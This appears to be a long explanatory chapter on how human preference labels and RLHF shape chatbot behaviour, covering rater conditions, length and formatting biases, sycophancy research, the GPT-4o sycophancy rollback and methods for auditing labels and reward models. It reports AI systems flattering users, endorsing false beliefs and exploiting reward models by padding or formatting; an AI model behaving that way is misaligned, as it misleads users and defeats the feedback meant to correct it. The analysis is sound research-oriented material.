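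Many data workers have worse conditions. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

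The survey covers several kinds of data work and comes from organisations that campaign for these workers, so the percentages may not hold for chatbot raters in general. It also didn't measure label quality. But a time limit that people can't meet gives them a reason to judge by length, tone and formatting.

The clearest sign that a rater is rushing is that they spend no longer on long answers than on short ones. Two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read at a normal pace, so a rater who chooses between them in 40 seconds can't have read both in full. If most raters finish close to the time limit, the limit is probably too short, and dismissing the slowest raters would make the labels worse.

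### Raters who secretly use AI

Raters under pressure can also hand the work to a chatbot. One contractor dismissed from an OpenAI project told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". Another said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. These accounts don't reliably show how common the practice is, but the incentive is obvious because a chatbot can produce a choice and a plausible explanation in seconds.

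According to the internal document Cox obtained, reviewers who check other contractors' work must not use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which supplied some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI.

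These signs appear mostly in written explanations, so they are little help when raters only click on the better answer. In that case, the developer can have a few popular chatbots judge the same pairs and compare their choices with the raters' choices, using close pairs on which careful people often disagree. If most raters agree with a particular chatbot 65% of the time and one rater agrees with it 95% of the time, that rater's work needs a closer look.

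None of this proves that somebody used AI. Some people write formally or use a lot of dashes, and a rater working in a second language may have learned stock phrases. Keeping the reasons for suspicion secret also makes it hard for an innocent rater to answer the accusation. Before dismissing anyone, a reviewer could ask them to talk through a few new comparisons on a call. Someone who did the work should be able to say what they noticed in each answer.

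## What raters and users reward without being asked

Instructions never cover everything that differs between two answers. A rater judging accuracy and helpfulness can also see that one answer is longer, has neater headings or takes the user's side. When the answers are otherwise about equal, these differences can decide the rater's choice. The developer never asked for them and may not know that they influenced the labels.

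### How a slight preference grows

Suppose responses that open with a compliment win 55% of comparisons with otherwise equally good responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The starting model opens with a compliment 20% of the time, so the odds of a compliment are 1 to 4. Training to the penalised optimum multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β). With β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and the share of responses with a compliment rises to 65%. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 55, and the share rises to 93%.

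| Win rate of responses with the trait | Score gap | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that a response either has the trait or doesn't, that raters like the trait equally on every prompt, and that the trait is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training reaches the optimum. The effect is smaller when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does, and larger if the reward model overstates the gap.

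A preference this slight is easy to miss in a pilot of 200 pairs. The developer would need nearly 800 pairs that differ in the trait for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains pairs of replies written by a language model, with one reply in each pair written from a prompt designed to make it worse. Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

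| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Average length before and after PPO | Reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last column by sorting responses by length into 20-token bins and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, responses of the same length scored hardly any better after training. Stack responses were already close to the length limit, which probably explains why more of their gain came from something other than length.

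WebGPT's raters had a slight preference for longer responses, about the same as in the worked case, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair to see why. The reward model's confidence stayed low on most pairs. The pairs it learned easily were mostly ones where raters had chosen the longer response, and its high-confidence errors usually favored the longer response too. The reward model therefore overstated the raters' preference for length before PPO began.

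Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length. With prompted OpenAI models as judges, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. These judges may favour long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

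### Formatting and favourite words

Chatbots often use bold text and bullet points, which are also more common in the responses people vote for. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing responses in about 50,000 Arena votes. The winners averaged 192 words, against 160 for the losers, and more often contained bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative phrases such as "Sure!" or "Certainly". Better models may use more formatting, so these counts don't prove that the formatting won the votes.

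For a cleaner test, the researchers took responses with a given feature and removed only that. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, counting ties as half a win. They tested these pairs only on models, not people, so the size of the human preference remains uncertain.

A reward model needs very little data to learn a preference for a kind of formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the remaining data chose lists only 51% of the time. They then added a few hundred pairs in which the response with a list always won. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, but the reward model now chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The filtered dataset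 could teach the reward model little about lists, so a few hundred consistent pairs were enough to create a preference. When the researchers used these reward models to label data for DPO, the trained models used bold text and lists more than before.

Word choice is a subtler case. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One had only its initial training, while Meta had tuned the other to follow instructions and human preferences. The tuned version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the untuned one, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.

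To test whether raters could be responsible, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subjects and of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers discarded careless work, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of the favoured words.

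The evidence for a clear preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test counts every choice as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for people and abstracts that appear more than once, and its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the range includes an even split. The researchers also picked the pairs with the largest differences in wording, so ordinary pairs would show a smaller effect.

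Even taken at face value, a 52.4% win rate would multiply a trait's odds by only 2.6 at β = 0.1, or 6.8 at β = 0.05, yet "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. People chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so on these figures preference training should have made that word rarer. Meta's raters may have had different tastes, or the model may have picked up the word by imitating example answers. Juzek and Ward made human feedback a more plausible cause of the stock vocabulary, but they didn't show that it was the main one.

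### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a taste for agreement in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the beliefs the user had stated or implied. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning:

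P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap split into the contributions of named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest, and truthfulness also helped a response win. Even a 6-point effect can change a model substantially, since a 56% win rate would take a trait from 20% of responses to 74% at β = 0.1. The analysis relies on GPT-4's labels for each pair of responses, and people may have chosen agreeable responses for some quality missing from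 the list of features.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers wrote a short correction and had a model write a fuller one that explained the mistake. They also had it write 4,096 replies agreeing with the user and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. The reward model for Claude 2 scored this agreeing reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the fuller correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and had no reason to feel flattered, so their errors in choosing the agreeing reply probably came from persuasion. This was a severe test because the agreeing replies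 were far more polished than a typical chatbot answer.

Training on such a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem as Anthropic trained it. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen responses repeated such mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning started, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

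Later work suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is judging and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how often the more agreeable response won and lost in three datasets. In Arena votes it won in 28.4% of cases and lost in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 points, and in the rest neither response was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, the dataset Meta collected in five countries. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Arena votes and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on votes about users' quarrels with their partners is therefore likely to produce a more sycophantic model than training on Community Alignment.

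### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias makes a trained model endorse false beliefs more often. Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing, and let M(agree) and M(correct) be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting replies. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) At the optimum,

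change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M(agree) − M(correct)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all replies. In the example of the compliments, this gives the same rise of 45 points at β = 0.1. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is undecided. If it almost never agrees with a false claim, training has little to amplify unless the gap in scores is very large.

Because M averages exponentials, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose a reward model gives every correction a score of 0.3. It gives nine in ten agreeing replies a score of 0, but gives the tenth a 1 because it is charming. Agreeing replies average only 0.1, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β at 1 does lower agreement slightly, to 46%. With β at 0.1, agreement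 rises to 99%, because the model has learned to give the charming reply.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several new replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more replies, the selected one agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, although selecting from samples is simpler than training and the replies came from explicit instructions to agree or correct.

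They also conjecture, but have not tested, that people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward agreement because they share the mistake in the prompt. An independent rater is less likely to share it. The conjecture fits the high figures for Arena and for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged replies in their own conversations, but those datasets differ from Community Alignment in too many other ways to confirm it.

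### Votes on Arena

Arena's voters write their own prompts and receive no guidance on what to value. Their tastes differ from those of people recruited for research. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that general Arena votes did not appear to favour politeness, unlike the other human datasets it examined. Arena votes also did little or nothing to encourage ethical caveats or less harmful answers. The subjects people bring matter a great deal. One response had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of Arena comparisons, but in only 20% of those in PRISM, where people mostly discussed values.

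A high place on Arena is good publicity, so companies have a reason to tune models for its voters. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, which had reached second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it ranked around thirtieth when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. They also released a sample of that version's contests, in which many of its answers were long and chatty, with plenty of emojis.

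The episode shows how far a company can raise a model's ranking without releasing a better model, but it doesn't show which changes won votes. Zhang and colleagues found no preference for emojis among Arena voters in their earlier data, so the emojis may have been a by-product of a warmer style. Meta didn't publish enough about the tuning for outsiders to separate the effects of the two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

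OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users found that the updated model praised them extravagantly and went along with bad ideas. By 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025). In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

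An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply is still 0.1 behind overall, but at a weight of 0.8 it is 0.1 ahead. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the share of flattering replies from 27% to 73%.

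OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off", but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check |

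The trial with users was a poor safeguard, because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a count of approvals, whether or not it serves people better. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source. The company overruled it because the numbers were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it collected feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to stop a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

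These are the company's own accounts, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so how much users' feedback contributed to the problem is unknown.

### When the preference is real

Some of these preferences may be justified. A longer answer may contain a step the user needs, a numbered list is easier to follow while assembling a shelf, and a model that agrees with a user who is right has given a correct answer. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, because longer answers may be more informative. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the favoured words are a fault, since the people who complain about "delve" and the people who rate answers may have different ideas of good English.

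Training can still distort a real preference. If people choose a list 55% of the time, that is probably because lists suit some questions and not others. A model that uses lists in 93% of its answers will often use them where they don't fit. A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that only tends to accompany what readers value. Readers may like long answers for the facts in them, but if scores rise with length alone, the language model can raise its scores by padding its answers.

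To test whether people reward a trait itself or the content that usually comes with it, researchers can vary the trait while keeping the content fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did for their models. For example, if people still prefer the longer of two answers with the same information, they are rewarding length itself.

### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to name the bias in the rater instructions, as Nvidia did when it told raters to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. Evidence that this works on people is mostly indirect. OpenAI's second summarisation project listed conciseness among its criteria, but the trained models still wrote longer summaries. Zhang and colleagues did find weaker formatting preferences in a dataset whose judge had scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were averaged. They suggest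 that the separate questions drew attention away from format, but the judge was GPT-4, not a person, and the dataset also differed from the others in other ways.

Before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The responses selected this way were consistently less sycophantic than those the reward model selected without the exchange, though the method still fell well short of a judge that always knew the truth.

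Changing the pairs is a more direct approach. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer responses won as often as shorter ones at every difference in length:

| Dataset | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

The results differed widely across datasets. On Stack, the final model wrote shorter answers than before training, and the simulated judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little except length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length. Some of the drop in accuracy does not mean that the reward model got worse, because the unseen pairs also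 favour longer responses, and a reward model that ignores length can't use that pattern to predict which response was preferred.

Another method kept all the pairs and added new ones, in which a response written for the prompt was labelled better than one written for a different prompt. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any of the three datasets. But the models still wrote longer answers after PPO than before it. Penalising length during PPO often stopped the model from improving its reward at all.

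Statistical correction keeps the data and changes the loss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure traits such as length and tone in every response and add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. (They call the method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset.) In simplified form:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − λ₁K)))] + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between scores and traits)

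K is 1 when the two responses match on the measured traits and falls towards 0 as they differ. It works like Llama 2's margin but is largest for matched pairs, so the reward model learns more from pairs in which length can't explain the choice. The last term penalises scores that rise or fall with a trait across a batch. The penalty is 0.52 × λ₂ at a correlation of 0.72 and 0.12 × λ₂ at 0.35.

Ye and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and that the trained models depend less on these shortcuts. The method handles several traits together, but someone has to identify each trait and find a way to measure it. The last term also discourages any link between length and score, including the part that exists because longer answers are sometimes better.

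For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β × log(M(agree) / M(correct))

or zero if that is negative. For a plain gap of 0.20, the penalty is 0.20. In the example of the charming reply, it is 0.47 at β = 0.1, although agreeing replies scored lower on average. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman did find that subtracting a measure of agreement made selected responses less sycophantic.

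Penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs requires a detector that can recognise agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. A model trained with this penalty could stop saying "you're right" but still support the same mistake by selectively mentioning facts, and the detector may not catch this.

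## Checking what the data taught

A developer can't correct a bias in its labels until it has found it. It can look in four places between the rater's click and the finished model:

| Stage | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Give raters the same item again, or reword it | People who misunderstand a criterion in the same way every time |
| Criteria | Find which features of a response predict that it wins | Qualities the method can't measure, such as truth |
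| Reward model | Compare its scores with choices it hasn't seen | Mistakes that also affect those choices |
| Finished model | Test its behaviour on new prompts | Where the behaviour came from |

### Whether raters would give the same answer again

People often answer survey questions on subjects they have no opinion about. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters do the same, especially on questions of value. They distinguish four kinds of answer. The examples below are scores out of 100 that a single PRISM participant gave to the same reply on different occasions.

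| Kind of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | A standard greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
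| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The table covers only 44 repeats in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common each kind is among all ratings. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could have a real preference about a greeting, which is debatable because PRISM participants scored several opening replies together (an average of 3.75 replies, according to Verhoeven and colleagues). The same greeting might have received 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a friendlier one.

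Repeating an item is one of four tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. A developer can also reword the item, swap the order of two responses, or check whether a rater takes a consistent position across several items on one issue. The researchers tried rewording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This person may have had a firm view about sabotage but not recognised the second request as dangerous.

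For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the 13-point difference. Majorities also change by chance when fewer people vote, so the 18.6% should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random. The raters also scored prompts for harm rather than choosing between responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

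Repeated questions are easy to interpret when raters choose between two responses. If a rater has a firm preference on some pairs and guesses on the others, they will repeat their choice on all of the firm pairs and about half of the rest, so a rater who repeats 80% of their choices has a firm preference on only 60% of pairs. If raters repeat 95% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 63%, most of the disagreement comes from differences between raters, and better attention checks won't remove it.

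In PluriHarms, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the test by recruiting more carefully. Repeats also don't catch every problem. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, so the developer has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

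### Choices that changed without the rater noticing

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when somebody changes their choice moments after they make it. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a new page. On four of these pages, the response they had rejected appeared under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

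Participants reported the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed or unreported. One person had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When the page swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

The explanations give a more mixed picture than the headline figure:

| What the explanation contained | Cases |
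|---|---|
| A report of the swap | 18 |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 |
| Reasons too vague to match to either | 71 |

In about a third of cases, people described their original choice without mentioning that the page showed a different one. Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, with some manual checking.

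Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and an ordinary project would have stored the original click, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. It also involved only 50 people and one dataset. The page showed one response without the other, which made a swap harder to spot than it would be on many professional platforms.

The result is more worrying for written reasons, such as the justifications Project Lily's contractors have to give for their scores. In 42 of Wu's cases, people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence of why a rater made a choice, though they can still reveal a misread question or an unclear rule.

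### How bad labels can escape a test of accuracy

In a separate experiment, Wu swapped the winner and loser in some of the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for winners and losers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

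The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose one response wins 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, it wins 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, and the gap falls to 1. The reward model still gives the right response a higher score, so a test that only checks which response scores higher shows no change.

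A smaller gap does little harm if every gap shrinks equally, because the developer can rescale the scores. But the swapped labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Swapping half the labels removed all information about preferences from them, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

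Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection helped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores from the 50% reward model kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working. The size of the damage is uncertain because Wu used the reward model trained on the original labels as the judge, which favours that model's own selections. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning.

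Mistakes did far more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so tests with random errors may make a reward model look more robust than it is. All these results come from a single dataset whose original labels were already noisy, and larger reward models might be less affected.

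Besides accuracy, a developer should track score gaps and the correlation between scores and length, and have experts label a small set of close pairs for comparison. Reading the data also helps. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

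Developers can also check whether the reward model has learned a general rule or memorised particular pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different random subsets of the same data. For each pair, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. Training on a pair helped most when the person had strongly preferred one response. The models often predicted these preferences correctly only after training on them, even though strong preferences should be the easiest to predict. A developer who measures accuracy on training pairs could easily mistake this memorisation for an understanding of what people like.

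### Recovering criteria from the choices

Even consistent labels can reward something the developer never asked for. Sharma and colleagues looked for this by listing 23 features in advance, but that approach can't find a feature nobody thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features automatically in three steps:

1. They convert each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair.
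2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
3. They estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in length.

Before anyone has paid for a label, the second step shows what can be learned from a dataset. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses mostly differed in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while in Community Alignment they differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice. Because the two projects had generated their responses differently, the same things could not be learned from both datasets, even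 though the instruction was the same.

The third step shows what people chose. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

Some results need a closer look before a developer acts on them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. People may dislike environmental advice in general, or only when they asked about something else.

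Using these features alone, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices with about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. When raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Given Wu's results, a match is better evidence that a feature is noticeable than that it decided the choice.

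The method can't show whether raters reward correct answers. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to capture correctness. The features are only correlated with people's choices, but the researchers tested one by changing the data. They relabelled the Arena examples in which people had voted against responses that refused harmful requests. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37% higher on a standard safety test, with no loss of overall performance. This is good evidence that the original labels affected the reward model.

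### Turning choices into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover something closer to a set of rater instructions. They show a language model a pair of responses and the rater's choice, and ask it for rules that would explain the choice. They group similar rules, keep one from each group and test how well each predicts the choices in the data. The best predictors form a short list, which they call a constitution. A language model then uses the list to judge pairs it hasn't seen.

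A language model may already share most people's tastes, so agreement with ordinary labels is weak evidence that a constitution captured anything from the data. So the researchers reversed every label in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one recovered from 65 pairs, which shows that the constitution contained information about the unusual preferences.

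The method can also suggest why groups differ. One group of PRISM participants ranked Mistral 7B unusually highly, and the recovered rules suggested that they liked its conciseness. But the analysis used only 30 pairs, with none held back for testing, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test on new people.

A language model can suggest plausible reasons for people's votes without identifying their actual reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Arena votes, then sorted the reasons into categories. 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons, with clarity, thoroughness and accuracy the most common. When 50 people saw some of the votes, they accepted the suggested reason more than 70% of the time, but they were explaining other people's choices. GPT-4o may list accuracy because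 the winning answer was accurate, even if the voter never checked it.

Written principles also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. If a list contains both "prefer the more concise response" and "prefer the more thorough response", the two will conflict on most pairs of responses, and the list doesn't specify which takes priority. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on three datasets. They applied the same principles in two ways, once by giving a language model the whole list and once by counting how many principles favoured each response. The two methods picked the same winner only 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers improved the principles.

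Even a single principle was ambiguous. When two language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer 81% of the time when it repeated the task. The reconstructed choices matched the human ones in only about 65% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

Principles recovered from preference data are most useful as hypotheses to test. A developer can run the recovery method with two or three language models, keep the principles that appear in every model's results, and compare those with its rater instructions. If "prefer longer answers" appears among the recovered principles but not in the instructions, the developer can test raters on pairs of answers that differ only in length.

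### Testing the finished model

Raters can reward a trait without it becoming common in the model, so the developer also has to test the model itself. One way is to have the people who supplied the labels judge the trained model, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did for models personalised with individual people's feedback. This directly tests whether a model has learned what somebody likes. But a person who rewarded flattery the first time may well do so again, so the developer should also count factual errors.

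Even a thorough test can't show whether a behaviour came from the rater instructions or from something else, such as the example answers the model imitated.

### An experiment on the instructions themselves

To find out whether instructions cause a behaviour, researchers would have to change the instructions and nothing else. Existing studies do only part of this. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different guidelines on hate speech, but compared only their labels. Kern and colleagues trained models on labels from randomly assigned groups, but they varied the screen layout instead of the instructions, and the models were classifiers. Experiments on question wording have used a grid game rather than a language model. Movva and colleagues changed labels and saw a reward model change, but didn't give raters new instructions. OpenAI suspected that telling contractors to reward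 humility made InstructGPT hedge, but didn't train a second version without that instruction.

That suspicion would make a good test case. The experiment could work like this:

1. Write two versions of the instructions. Version A tells raters to reward humility about what can be known, while version B omits that sentence and is otherwise identical.
2. Fix the prompts and responses in advance. Include plenty of pairs in which one response hedges and the other gives the same content plainly.
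3. Divide raters at random into eight groups and give four groups each version. Every group labels the same pairs with the same training, pay and screen layout.
4. Fit a reward model to each group's labels and use it to train a language model. Keep the starting model, algorithm and β the same throughout.
5. Ask all eight models new questions with clear answers. People who don't know which version was behind each model then count the unnecessary hedges.

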